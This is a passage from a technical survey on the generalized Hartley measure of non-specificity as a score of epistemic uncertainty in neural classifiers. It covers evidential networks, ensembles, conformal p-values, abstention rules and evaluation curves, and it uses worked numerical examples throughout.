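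The budget distorts GH because mass can only go to sets on the list. A hundred classes have 4,950 pairs, so a budget of 200 covers at most 4% of them. If an image should be described as "one of these two" and the pair is missing, the mass has to go to the single classes, which add nothing to GH, or to a larger set. Each unit of mass that moves from a pair to the full set adds 5.64 bits. An unfamiliar image is especially likely to need a missing set, because the list reflects which classes look alike in the training data.

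The alternating-sign form of the Möbius inverse is correct only if the budget includes every subset of the set whose mass is being computed. For example, a budget might contain the three single animals and the full set but no pairs, with beliefs of 0.5 for cat, 0 for dog and fox, and 1 for the full set. Leaving the missing pairs out of the alternating sum gives the full set a mass of 1.5. Working from small sets to large ones, and subtracting from each set's belief the masses already found for its subsets, gives the correct mass of 0.5.

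Manchingal and colleagues measure uncertainty in random-set networks with the entropy of the pignistic distribution and the credal width of the predicted class. The networks were not designed around the generalized Hartley measure (GH).

### Evidence counts

*Evidential deep learning*, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, changes an ordinary classifier very little. The network outputs a non-negative number e for each class, its evidence, which works like a count of past examples. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over probability vectors. With K classes, the parameters sum to S, the total evidence plus K. The mass of a class is e/S, and the remaining mass, K/S, goes to the full set. This remainder is the *vacuity*. GH is therefore

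GH = (K/S) × log2 K.

For evidence (8, 1, 1), S is 13, so the masses are 8/13, 1/13 and 1/13, and the vacuity is 3/13, or about 0.231. GH is 0.231 × 1.585, or about 0.37 bits. The evidence is easy to confuse with the Dirichlet parameters. If (8, 1, 1) were the parameters, the evidence would be (7, 0, 0), and GH would be about 0.48 bits.

Non-specificity here depends only on the total evidence. Evidence vectors (4, 3, 3) and (10, 0, 0) both also give 0.37 bits, although the first barely favours any class. The two differ in entropy or conflict.

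Manchingal and colleagues use another method for the same networks. They draw 100 probability vectors from the Dirichlet distribution, take the smallest probability of each event over the draws as its lower probability, and compute GH from those. For evidence (8, 1, 1), this typically gives about 0.75 bits with 100 draws and 0.95 with 1,000. A Dirichlet distribution can produce a vector close to any given one, so with enough draws GH approaches its maximum whatever the evidence is. In their tests, GH averaged 2.267 nats out of a possible 2.303 on CIFAR-10, and 2.260 on a set of handwritten digits, where the same method classified 94% of the images correctly. These values largely reflect the sampling, and the vacuity formula could give very different ones.

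Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, use only the mean of each Dirichlet distribution, here (9/13, 2/13, 2/13). The mean is a single probability distribution, so one network's output has a GH of 0. They obtain a credal set by training several networks from different random starting points and combining their means.

A single network can also combine several sources of evidence. The network in Sulc's *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) has three output heads. Each head turns its evidence into masses with the formula above, and the layer then combines the three mass functions. Sulc replaces Dempster's rule with Yager's 1987 rule, which moves conflicting mass to the full set instead of discarding it. For the cat and dog prototypes above, the full set would get 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and GH would be 0.79 bits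 instead of 0.45.

Sulc's main reason for switching to Yager's rule is numerical. Dempster's rule divides by one minus the conflict, so small changes in the inputs have large effects when the heads disagree strongly. In a test with a conflict of 0.9998, the largest derivative was about 5,000, while under Yager's rule it never exceeds 1. The switch also changes the scale of GH. On the tenth of CIFAR-10 test images about which human labellers disagreed most, the average mass on the full set was 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's, which gives a GH of 0.146 and 0.017 bits. The two rules ranked images by human disagreement about equally well, so the choice matters mainly when the value of GH itself is used. That value also depends on the training loss, which penalizes mass on the full set. Sulc says this penalty sets the general level of the mass.

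### Ensembles and Bayesian samples

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, so drawing weights repeatedly also gives a collection of predictions. People usually average the predicted probabilities, but the average is a single distribution, so its GH is 0. Measuring the disagreement between the predictions requires computing GH before averaging.

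Suppose three classifiers assign cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any of the three classifiers gives it.

| Event | Lower probability | Weight from the Möbius inverse |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat or dog | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cat or fox | 0.6 | 0 |
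| dog or fox | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| any of the three | 1 | 0.1 |

GH is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.585, or about 0.36 bits.

Adding a member to the ensemble can lower these minimums but never raise them, so GH either rises or stays the same. For example, a fourth classifier that gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) raises GH from 0.36 to 0.66 bits. Manchingal and colleagues varied the number of networks from 5 to 30 and the number of Bayesian samples from 50 to 500. Their evaluation score, which includes GH, rose with both numbers, and more steeply for ensembles. Their main comparison uses 15 ensemble members and 100 Bayesian samples, so part of any difference in GH between the two methods may come from these numbers.

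The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of classes. For ten classes, writing out the Möbius inverse for every set takes about 59,000 terms, while a standard shortcut that handles one class at a time needs only 5,120 subtractions. For a hundred classes there are about 10^30 sets, too many to list. Manchingal and colleagues therefore compute lower probabilities for only a limited number of sets, chosen as in random-set networks. In the table above, leaving out "dog or fox" and giving its mass to the full set would raise GH from 0.36 to 0.42 bits.

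### Class-wise intervals

Another method keeps only the smallest and largest probability of each class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build credal sets from ensembles in this way, and some networks output such intervals directly. If class k has the interval from l(k) to u(k), the credal set contains every distribution that stays within all the intervals. The lower probability of a set A is then

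the larger of Σ l(k) over the classes in A, and 1 − Σ u(k) over the classes outside A.

The first term is a lower bound because the probabilities of the classes in A sum to at least the sum of their lower bounds. The second is a lower bound because the other classes can take at most the sum of their upper bounds, which leaves the rest for A. In the ensemble above, the intervals are 0.5 to 0.7 for cat, 0.1 to 0.4 for dog and 0.1 to 0.3 for fox. The lower probability of "cat or dog" is the larger of 0.6 and 1 − 0.3, which is 0.7. The Möbius inverse and the GH formula then apply as before.

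With three classes, the result always matches the minimum over members, because every pair is the complement of a single class. With four or more classes, intervals can lose information. For example, each of the four results of the two linked coins has a probability between 0 and 0.5, but these intervals don't imply that each coin is fair, so GH rises from 0.83 to 1.17 bits. The interval credal set always contains the original one, so this error never lowers GH.

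### Negative weights

Both methods can produce negative weights, which Manchingal and colleagues set to zero, as random-set networks do. A negative weight shows only that the lower probability is not a belief function. The lower probability can still be *coherent*, meaning that it equals the minimum over its own credal set. Manchingal and colleagues say that setting negative weights to zero ensures coherence, but a minimum over ensemble members is already coherent.

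The effect on GH can be large. Suppose three classifiers each rule out a different animal and split their probability evenly between the other two. Each pair of animals gets a weight of 0.5, and the full set gets −0.5. The next table shows GH in bits for this ensemble and for the linked coins.

| Credal set | Maximum | All weights kept | Negative weights set to zero | Remaining weights rescaled to sum to one |
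|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classifiers | 1.585 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Linked coins, minimum over members | 2 | 0.83 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Linked coins, class-wise intervals | 2 | 1.17 | 3.17 | 1.585 |

Without rescaling, GH for the linked coins is up to twice its maximum possible value. Rescaling brings it back into range but leaves it well above the correct values. Abellán and Moral proved that the original formula works with negative weights and never falls when the credal set grows, so there is no reason to remove the negative weights when only GH is needed. A user who also needs a valid mass function, for example to combine it with another by Dempster's rule, has to accept some approximation.

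### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction avoids both the exponential cost and the negative weights. The method needs a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled images that played no part in training. Every pair of an image and a label gets a score for how badly they fit, such as one minus the probability the classifier gives the label. With n calibration images, the *p-value* of a candidate label is

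(1 + the number of calibration images whose score is at least as high) / (n + 1).

If there are 99 calibration images and 19 of them fit their true labels at least as badly as the new photograph fits "fox", the p-value of fox is 20/100, or 0.2. The prediction set at a given error level contains the labels whose p-values exceed that level.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* turns the p-values into GH in three steps. It first raises the largest p-value to 1, since otherwise no probability distribution would fit them. Then it sorts them in descending order, with α(1) = 1 and α(K+1) = 0. The set of the j highest-ranked labels gets mass α(j) − α(j+1), so

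GH = Σ [α(j) − α(j+1)] log2 j, where the sum runs over j = 1 to K.

P-values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give the masses of the running example, and therefore a GH of 0.617 bits. After sorting, the computation is linear in the number of labels, so it is practical with a thousand classes.

Rearranging the sum gives the second-largest p-value a weight of 1, the third 0.585, and the tenth 0.152. GH therefore depends mostly on the labels ranked just below the first, although many labels with small p-values can together still contribute substantially.

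The first step can hide the fact that an image resembles nothing in the calibration data. Suppose such an image has p-values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Raising the largest to 1 leaves 1, 0.02 and 0.01, and GH is only 0.026 bits, as if the classifier were almost certain of its answer. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* acknowledges that this adjustment removes the warning an empty prediction set would give, and suggests reporting the original largest p-value separately.

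GH also means something different here. If a classifier's output gave the exact probabilities of a fair coin, heads and tails would fit equally well and have the same p-value, so raising one p-value to 1 would leave the other positive. GH would then be positive, whereas it is 0 for the mass function of a fair coin. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* therefore treats GH computed this way as a measure of total uncertainty, which includes chance.

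### Comparing values across tasks

The maximum of GH, log2 K, grows with the number of classes, so *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* divides GH by it, as Bronevich and Lepskiy do. The normalized score is the same whether GH is measured in bits or nats, and the division doesn't change the ranking of predictions within one task.

Across tasks with different numbers of classes, the raw score measures how much work remains to identify the class, while the normalised score measures how much of the possible ignorance remains. A forecast with all its mass on one pair of classes always has a GH of 1 bit, since one yes-or-no question is enough to identify the class, but its normalised score is 0.63 with three classes, 0.30 with ten and 0.10 with a thousand.

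Dividing GH by log2 K does not make evidential networks with different numbers of classes comparable, because their normalised GH is the vacuity, K/S, which depends on K even when the evidence is the same. With a total evidence of 10, the vacuity is 0.23 for three classes, 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. This happens because the method adds K to the total evidence to get S. Sulc writes this added constant as a separate weight W and sets it to K. A fixed W would give the same vacuity for the same evidence in every task, but its value would still be arbitrary. With the same evidence of 10, the vacuity is 0.09 for W = 1 and 0.91 for W = 100.

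### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, since at each step it chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *Epistemic Deep Learning* adapts random-set networks to this task. At each step, the model outputs a belief function, converts it into masses and then into a probability distribution, and draws the next token from that distribution. The thesis uses credal width, not GH, to measure the epistemic uncertainty of random-set networks.

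GH would be easy to compute from the same masses but harder to interpret. The thesis tests a version of Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so GH can be as high as about 15 bits per token, and its value depends heavily on which sets are in the budget. Mass on {"big", "large"} would also raise GH, although the choice between the two words hardly changes the answer.

One can also ask a language model to state its uncertainty as a range, such as "between 60% and 80%". According to *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Yang and colleagues used the maximum mean imprecision in 2026 to measure how imprecise such statements are. For a yes-or-no question with events as test functions, this measure and GH both equal the width of the range, which is 0.2 in this example.

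With more than two answers, the formula for class-wise intervals applies. If a model outputs 50–70% for one answer, 10–40% for a second and 10–30% for a third, GH is 0.36 bits and the largest event gap is 0.3. A model can also output ranges that no probability distribution satisfies, such as 50–60%, 30–40% and 30–40%, whose lower ends add up to 110%. GH is then undefined until someone adjusts the ranges, and the result depends on the adjustment.

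## The argument that non-specific predictions deserve less confidence

A GH value beside each prediction looks like a ready-made confidence score. A user could trust the predictions with low GH, and decline those with high GH or check them by hand. The case for doing so has three premises:

- Mass on sets of several classes reflects what the model does not know about an input.
- GH measures how much the model does not know.
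- The less a model knows about an input, the less its answer deserves trust.

Here, a model's knowledge about an input means the extent to which its training data determine that input's class probabilities. If all three premises hold, confidence should fall as GH rises. Each premise has exceptions, and the exceptions to the third weaken the argument most.

### Can training teach a network how ignorant it is?

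Networks can learn class probabilities because each label is a random draw from the class probabilities of its image, and the average logarithmic loss is lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that training data offer no such feedback about ignorance. The data contain no draws from the model's state of knowledge, so there is no true value to train towards.

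Bengs and colleagues examine networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, whose evidence counts determine GH. The usual loss is an average over the probability vectors drawn from this distribution. If the underlying loss is convex, as the logarithmic loss is, this average is never lower than the loss of the mean vector, so training favours a Dirichlet distribution concentrated on a single point. For a coin that landed heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.7, which makes GH 0. GH is also 0 after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

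Developers prevent the collapse by adding a penalty for moving away from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, multiplied by a number λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated where this leads. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, several of the most common losses give each class an evidence count equal to its true probability divided by λ. The counts then add up to 1/λ for every input, so with K classes

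GH = K / (K + 1/λ) × log2 K.

With ten classes, GH is 0.30 bits if λ is 0.01 and 1.66 bits if λ is 0.1. For a coin with λ = 1, it is 0.67 bits, even after unlimited tosses. The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor anything about the individual input. GH follows from the developer's choice of λ, and it cannot rank familiar inputs because they all have the same value. Any differences in practice come from imperfect training.

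Shen and colleagues checked this on real images and found that larger training sets made the networks more accurate but left their average epistemic uncertainty almost unchanged. The formula does not cover the squared-error loss in Sensoy and colleagues' original method, but training with that loss also has a fixed target that depends on λ and not on the sample size.

Bengs and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the penalty, but Shen and colleagues found an error in two of their three proofs. With the error corrected, the theorem about penalties that are too small no longer holds. The theorem about large penalties holds in a stronger form, because the distribution does not narrow to a point for any positive λ.

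The simulation in *Pitfalls* also fits poorly with the paper's argument. With λ = 1, the entropy of the learned distribution for a fair coin falls from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. These figures match a penalty applied once to the whole data set, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, whereas the losses the paper criticizes apply it to every example. Under a single penalty, ignorance decreases as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues consider imitating this by lowering λ as the data set grows. By the formula above, that would lower GH for all familiar images, including those with few similar images in the training set.

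Some methods apply the loss to the mean of the Dirichlet distribution instead. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that many Dirichlet distributions then fit the labels equally well. The parameters (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) have the same mean and therefore the same loss, but GH is 1.19 bits for the first and 0.01 for the second. Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples from different starting points, and the Dirichlet parameters varied widely. A penalty reduces the variation, but it does so by imposing what they call an "uncertainty budget" on the training examples, and λ sets the size of that budget.

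To judge whether the resulting values represent ignorance faithfully, Jürgens and colleagues compared them with the spread of predictions that an ordinary network produces when retrained on fresh samples. They estimated this spread from 100 retrainings on a simulated task with one input feature and two classes. The evidential networks differed substantially from this standard, especially where there were no training data, and trying values of λ from 0 to 0.5 did not change the pattern much. The standard is debatable, since it depends on the network design and the training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the truth about ignorance. But it does shrink as data accumulate, which is a minimum requirement for a measure of ignorance.

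Random-set networks output beliefs in sets of classes and need no Dirichlet distribution, but they also learn from single labels. Suppose that 60% of the images with a certain appearance show cats and the rest show dogs. The training target is 1 for {cat} in 60% of cases, 1 for {dog} in the other 40%, and always 1 for {cat, dog}. A loss that is lowest at the average target, such as squared error, leads to beliefs of 0.6, 0.4 and 1. The Möbius inverse then gives the pair a mass of 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. This is correct with unlimited data, because nothing is left to learn. With less data, the pair gets mass only when the network's belief in it exceeds the sum of its beliefs in {cat} and {dog}, and nothing in the loss ties the size of that excess to the shortage of data.

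### Ignorance that follows the data

The first premise is safer for methods that derive undivided belief from something that changes with the amount of data. Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the training set, then train one more network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The uncertainty of this last network does fall as the training set grows. The drawback is that the method requires training many networks, which evidential deep learning was meant to avoid. Computing GH directly from an ensemble's lower probabilities relies on the same idea, because the members should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere.

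*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set from the training images that resemble the new one. A trained network turns every image into a list of features. Each training image then adds evidence for its own label, with a weight between 0 and 1 that decreases as its distance from the new image grows. The method takes all distributions that explain this evidence at least α times as well as the best-fitting one, and finds the smallest and largest probability they give each class. These ranges define the credal set.

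Suppose there are two classes, α is 0.1 and the evidence is split evenly between them. If the total evidence is 10, the probability of either class lies between 0.20 and 0.80, and GH is 0.61 bits. If it is 1,000, the range is 0.47 to 0.53, and GH is 0.07 bits. The choice of α still matters, because with total evidence of 10, α = 0.5 would give 0.36 bits instead of 0.61. But GH now falls as evidence accumulates for any α below 1, and it is high for images that resemble nothing in the training set. The weak point is the feature list, because the method will treat an unfamiliar image as familiar if the network gives it nearly the same features as familiar images.

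Conformal prediction does not try to learn ignorance from labels, but GH computed from conformal p-values includes chance as well as ignorance, and more data does not remove the part that comes from chance. If a fair coin toss between two labels decided the label of every image, even a perfect classifier would get a GH of 1 bit, the value for complete ignorance. Similarly, in a controlled experiment in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, the credal set kept a positive size when labels were partly random, even with a perfect classifier, and shrank to a point only when each input determined its label.

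With n calibration images, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so conformal GH is at least log2 K / (n + 1), even for a perfect classifier. With a thousand classes, this minimum is about 0.1 bits for 99 calibration images and 0.002 bits for 5,000. It is the same for every input, so it hardly affects a ranking. The mixture of chance and ignorance in conformal GH matters more, and it may even improve a ranking by confidence, since chance causes errors too. If so, conformal GH works for a reason outside the three premises. For common conformal methods that predict numbers instead of classes, *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* proves that measures of this type, computed over the p-values, are identical for every input, so they cannot rank inputs at all.

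### Ignorance about probabilities and ignorance about the answer

If a method overcame these problems and its credal sets contained exactly the distributions that the data leave open, GH would measure ignorance about the class probabilities. Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that in machine learning the relevant uncertainty is about the best prediction, and some ignorance about probabilities does not affect which prediction is best.

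If one forecast for a yes-or-no question puts the probability of yes between 0.48 and 0.52, and another puts it between 0.70 and 1.00, GH is 0.04 bits for the first and 0.30 bits for the second. Learning the exact probability might change the better answer under the first forecast, but not under the second, because yes is the better answer throughout the second interval.

The *regret* of an answer is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knew the true probabilities. If the loss counts errors, answering yes has a regret of up to 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 for the narrow forecast and 0 for the wide one. GH ranks the two forecasts in the opposite order. If the user instead needs the probability itself, for example to set an insurance premium, and the loss is the squared error, stating the midpoint has a regret of up to 0.0004 for the narrow forecast and 0.0225 for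 the wide one, which is the same order as GH. So whether GH measures the ignorance that matters depends on the loss, which is not in its formula.

Hüllermeier and colleagues build their alternative on *dominance*. One answer dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set. For the wide forecast, yes is at least 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 times as probable as no, so yes dominates. For the narrow forecast, the best ratio guaranteed for either answer is 0.48/0.52 ≈ 0.92, so neither dominates. Rescaling this ratio gives their two-class measure of total uncertainty, which equals the largest chance of error that the safer answer could have. It is 0.30 for the wide forecast and 0.52 for the narrow one.

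With more classes, GH also counts distinctions that may not matter to the user. Mass on {Labrador, golden retriever} adds one bit per unit of mass even if the only question is whether the animal is a dog, and mass on {harmless mole, melanoma} adds the same amount. Löhr and colleagues avoid this problem by using the whole credal set in the decision. Their rule selects the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set, counting only losses above a threshold. The rule still needs the credal set, but the set's size alone does not determine the forecast.

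### Chow's rule and two reversed rankings

Even ignorance that affects the decision is only one source of error. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule in modern terms. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and d, between 0 and 1, to an abstention. The average loss from answering is the probability of error, so the classifier should answer when that probability is at most d and abstain otherwise.

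The rule still holds if the user instead fixes the share of inputs that the classifier must answer. Suppose the classifier answers one input with a 40% chance of error and declines another with a 10% chance. Swapping the two keeps the share of answers the same and reduces the expected number of errors, so the best selection has no such pair. Paplhám and colleagues note that versions of the problem with a limit on the error rate have the same solution.

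The chance of error is the sum of the best possible classifier's error rate, which comes from chance in the labels, and the regret, which comes from ignorance. The third premise is wrong because it ignores the best classifier's error rate. A three-class evidential network shows the effect more strongly than the two intervals do. Evidence (50, 50, 50) gives a vacuity of 3/153 and a GH of 0.03 bits, although the forecast is a three-way tie. Evidence (2, 0, 0) gives a vacuity of 3/5 and a GH of 0.95 bits, although all of it supports one class.

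| Forecast | GH | Possible chance of error | Chance of error by pignistic probability | Yager's conflict measure E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes between 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Yes between 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Evidence (50, 50, 50) | 0.03 | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Evidence (2, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

In both pairs, the forecast with the higher GH is safer, because its highest possible chance of error is below the lowest possible for the other forecast (0.30 against 0.48, and 0.60 against 0.65). If abstaining has a loss of 0.5, Chow's rule with pignistic probabilities leads to an answer on evidence (2, 0, 0) and an abstention on (50, 50, 50). No cut-off on GH can reproduce these decisions, because any limit that admits the first forecast (GH 0.95) also admits the second (GH 0.03).

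The comparison assumes the evidence counts are reliable, which is generous given how networks learn them. It also starts each class's Dirichlet parameter at 1, so two units of evidence are enough to make the leading class 60% probable. But any doubts about the counts also apply to the GH computed from them.

The third premise is more defensible when the forecasts are equally subject to chance. Suppose that the probability of yes lies between 0.7 and 0.9 for one input and between 0.6 and 1.0 for another. Both intervals have a midpoint of 0.8, but the highest possible chance that a prediction of yes is wrong is 0.3 for the first input and 0.4 for the second. A cautious user should prefer the first, which has the lower GH. A user who goes by pignistic probabilities would treat the two alike, so even here the premise needs an assumption about the user's attitude to ignorance.

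### Replies on behalf of GH

A defender of GH can accept all this and reply that Chow's rule uses the wrong criterion. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) supports this reply formally. Its classifier minimises expected regret instead of expected loss, and it abstains when the expected regret for an input exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining.

The regret rule makes sense when abstaining means referring the case to someone better informed. If a scan is so ambiguous that the best specialist would also be guessing, a referral gains nothing, and the classifier may as well answer. If the scan is unlike anything in the training set, a specialist could do much better. The classifier would refer both scans under Chow's rule, but only the unfamiliar one under the regret rule.

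Paplhám and colleagues connect the two rules. Suppose that a user wants as many answers as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret of those answers within limits. The best policy is a single cut-off on

(1 − w) × loss of the best possible classifier + w × regret,

with w between 1/2 and 1. At w = 1/2 this is Chow's rule, and at w = 1 it is the regret rule. Ignorance thus never gets less weight than chance, which supports the intuition behind the third premise. But chance drops out entirely only at w = 1, when regret is the sole concern.

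The theorem concerns regret, though, and GH is at best a proxy for it. For a Bayesian model, expected regret equals the mutual information between label and parameters under logarithmic loss, and the variance of the predicted mean under squared error. GH equals neither, and the wide forecast above has a GH of 0.30 bits but no regret under zero-one loss. A poor proxy may still work well in practice. On a set of CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, Paplhám and colleagues found that ranking images by total risk and by regret gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. On such data a score that tracks ignorance will also identify the errors, so the experiments cannot show whether it would do so where the two rankings differ.

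Another reply is that GH shows where more data would help. High GH suggests that labeling an input would give the model information about that input, but the value of a label depends mostly on how it changes predictions for other inputs, and an odd image may be unlike any later input.

Paplhám and colleagues tested the idea in a favourable form, using the current model's true regret instead of an estimate. They could calculate it because several people had labelled every image, and they treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities. On a group of real-world image sets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, labelling the images with the highest regret worked about as well as labelling random ones, or worse. It beat random choice on face photographs for age estimation, but in both cases choosing images by ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally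 worked better. If even the true regret is a poor guide to which images to label, the same argument gives little reason to expect GH to be a good one.

The defender can also pair GH with a measure of conflict, such as Yager's E in the table. The two forecasts that GH wrongly favours have high conflict, at 0.91 and 1.50 bits, while the other two have none. Adding the two measures gives 0.95 against 0.30 bits for the intervals and 1.53 against 0.95 bits for the evidence counts, which ranks both pairs correctly.

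The sum used in this repair is Lamata and Moral's total, which can fall when a forecaster withdraws a claim, as it did for the doubtful coin. The pignistic chance of error also puts both pairs in the right order, without using GH. And where risk and regret clearly differed in Paplhám and colleagues' data, the best weighted sum of a method's two uncertainty estimates came only slightly closer to the ideal ranking than the better estimate alone. GH and conflict together are more useful for explaining low confidence than for ranking predictions. High GH suggests that another scan is worth ordering, whereas high conflict with low GH suggests that another scan of the same kind would not help.

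### Unfamiliar inputs

The remaining reply is that GH detects unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often test epistemic uncertainty by mixing test images from the training source with images from elsewhere and checking whether the uncertainty scores separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such tests confuse being uncertain about a label with coming from a different source. A blurred photograph from the training source may be hard to label, while a cat of a breed missing from the training set comes from a different source but the classifier may be right to label it a cat with confidence.

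GH should handle the blurred photograph, since it is meant to exclude uncertainty that more data cannot remove. The unfamiliar cat is harder to handle. Li and colleagues argue that representing epistemic uncertainty does not fix the mismatch, and neither do larger models or more data.

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detector ranks inputs by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the input under the other source divided by its probability under the training source. This ratio does not depend on labels. Suppose that snow appears in one of every thousand training images and in every image from the other source. Snow then contributes a factor of a thousand to the ratio, however large the training set is. But a million training images include about a thousand with snow, which may be enough to learn to recognise cats in snow. GH would then be low, as it should be, and a detector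 based on GH would miss the snow.

A good detection score is therefore weak evidence for any of the three premises. Shen and colleagues found that evidential training closely resembles an existing detection method, which trains a network to produce a large total output for familiar inputs and a small one for others. In their CIFAR-10 tests, a smaller λ always improved detection, but by their formula it merely pushes GH towards zero for all familiar inputs, however little data there is. Jürgens and colleagues add that detection needs only relative values, which would explain how evidential networks can detect well even though the values themselves mean little. By the same reasoning, a poor detection score would not show that GH fails to measure ignorance about labels.

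Users care about unfamiliar inputs mainly because classifiers tend to get them wrong. A better test would measure these errors directly by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs, letting the classifier abstain, and counting the wrong answers among the inputs it classifies. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal score changes when detection and classification are combined in this way.

Even then, GH cannot show that an input belongs to none of the classes. If a photograph shows an owl, every answer from a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes is wrong, so Chow's rule would always abstain. A mass function over the three classes cannot express that the animal is none of them, because all its mass lies on sets of those classes. Even the vacuous prediction, with a GH of 1.585 bits, implies that the animal is one of the three, and an owl that looks enough like a cat may get a GH close to 0.

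## Experiments that rank predictions by non-specificity

Chow's rule gives little reason to expect that GH alone will separate a classifier's errors from its correct answers, but a weak proxy can still be useful, and several groups have measured how useful GH is. They compute a score for every test input, sort the inputs by it, and check whether the errors or the unfamiliar inputs gather at the uncertain end. How much a good result means depends on which other scores GH is compared with. The obvious baselines are the *maximum probability*, which is the probability of the most likely class, and the entropy of the predicted distribution, since both are available from any classifier with almost no extra computation.

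### Accuracy-rejection curves and AUROC

An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots a classifier's accuracy on the inputs that remain after it rejects the r% with the highest uncertainty scores, against r. Suppose a classifier answers ten questions, eight of them correctly, and its errors are the most and fourth most uncertain answers. Its accuracy is 8/10 with no rejections, 8/9 after one, 7/8 after two, 6/7 after three, and 1 from the fourth rejection on. The *area under the accuracy-rejection curve* (AUARC) is the average height of the curve, here about 0.94. It would be 0.97 if the errors were the two most uncertain answers, and 0.80 on average if the classifier rejected inputs at random.

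With many test inputs and an accuracy of a, random abstention gives an area of a, and a perfect ranking gives a(1 − ln a). For a classifier with 95% accuracy, these limits are 0.95 and 0.9987, so even the best measure adds less than 0.05 to the area. The area also increases with accuracy. A classifier with 98% accuracy that abstains at random scores 0.98, slightly more than the 0.979 of a classifier with 80% accuracy and a perfect ranking. The area is therefore a fair way to compare two uncertainty measures only if both rank the answers of the same classifier.

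To measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers use the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar images have a GH of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5. The same calculation can measure how well a score separates errors from correct answers.

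Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so a high area is no evidence that the GH values themselves are right.

### Random forests

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) tested GH on tabular data sets from the public UCI repository. They trained random forests of ten decision trees on 70% of each data set, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 runs. They summarised the disagreement between the trees' class probabilities in two ways.

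The Bayesian summary weights each tree by how well it fits the training data. It measures ignorance by *mutual information*, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With equal weights on the three classifiers in the earlier cat, dog and fox ensemble, the two entropies are 1.36 and 1.27 bits, so the mutual information is 0.09 bits.

The credal summary lets each tree's initial weight vary between half and twice an equal share, so the averaged prediction ranges over a credal set. If the three classifiers above fit the data equally well, this set is a half-size copy of the one they span, and GH is 0.18 bits instead of 0.36. Shaker and Hüllermeier chose the factor of two as a default and did not tune it.

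GH seemed to rank errors better than mutual information, and lower entropy seemed to do better than the Bayesian measure of chance. The two measures obtained by subtraction, upper entropy minus GH and upper entropy minus lower entropy, both did poorly. When Shaker and Hüllermeier ranked the answers by total uncertainty, the curves of the two summaries were almost indistinguishable. They showed curves for five data sets without giving areas, so it is unclear how much better GH and lower entropy did. They also compared GH only with other measures of ignorance, not with the entropy of the averaged prediction, the Bayesian measure of total uncertainty.

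A year later, Hüllermeier and colleagues concluded from their own tests that measures with better mathematical properties also perform better in practice. They also saw the poor rankings from the remainders as support for their doubts about splitting total uncertainty. The link between axioms and performance is looser than their conclusion suggests, because lower entropy did well in the random forests even though it violates monotonicity by falling when the credal set grows. Hüllermeier and colleagues themselves recommend choosing axioms to suit the application.

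### Sets and distributions from the same networks

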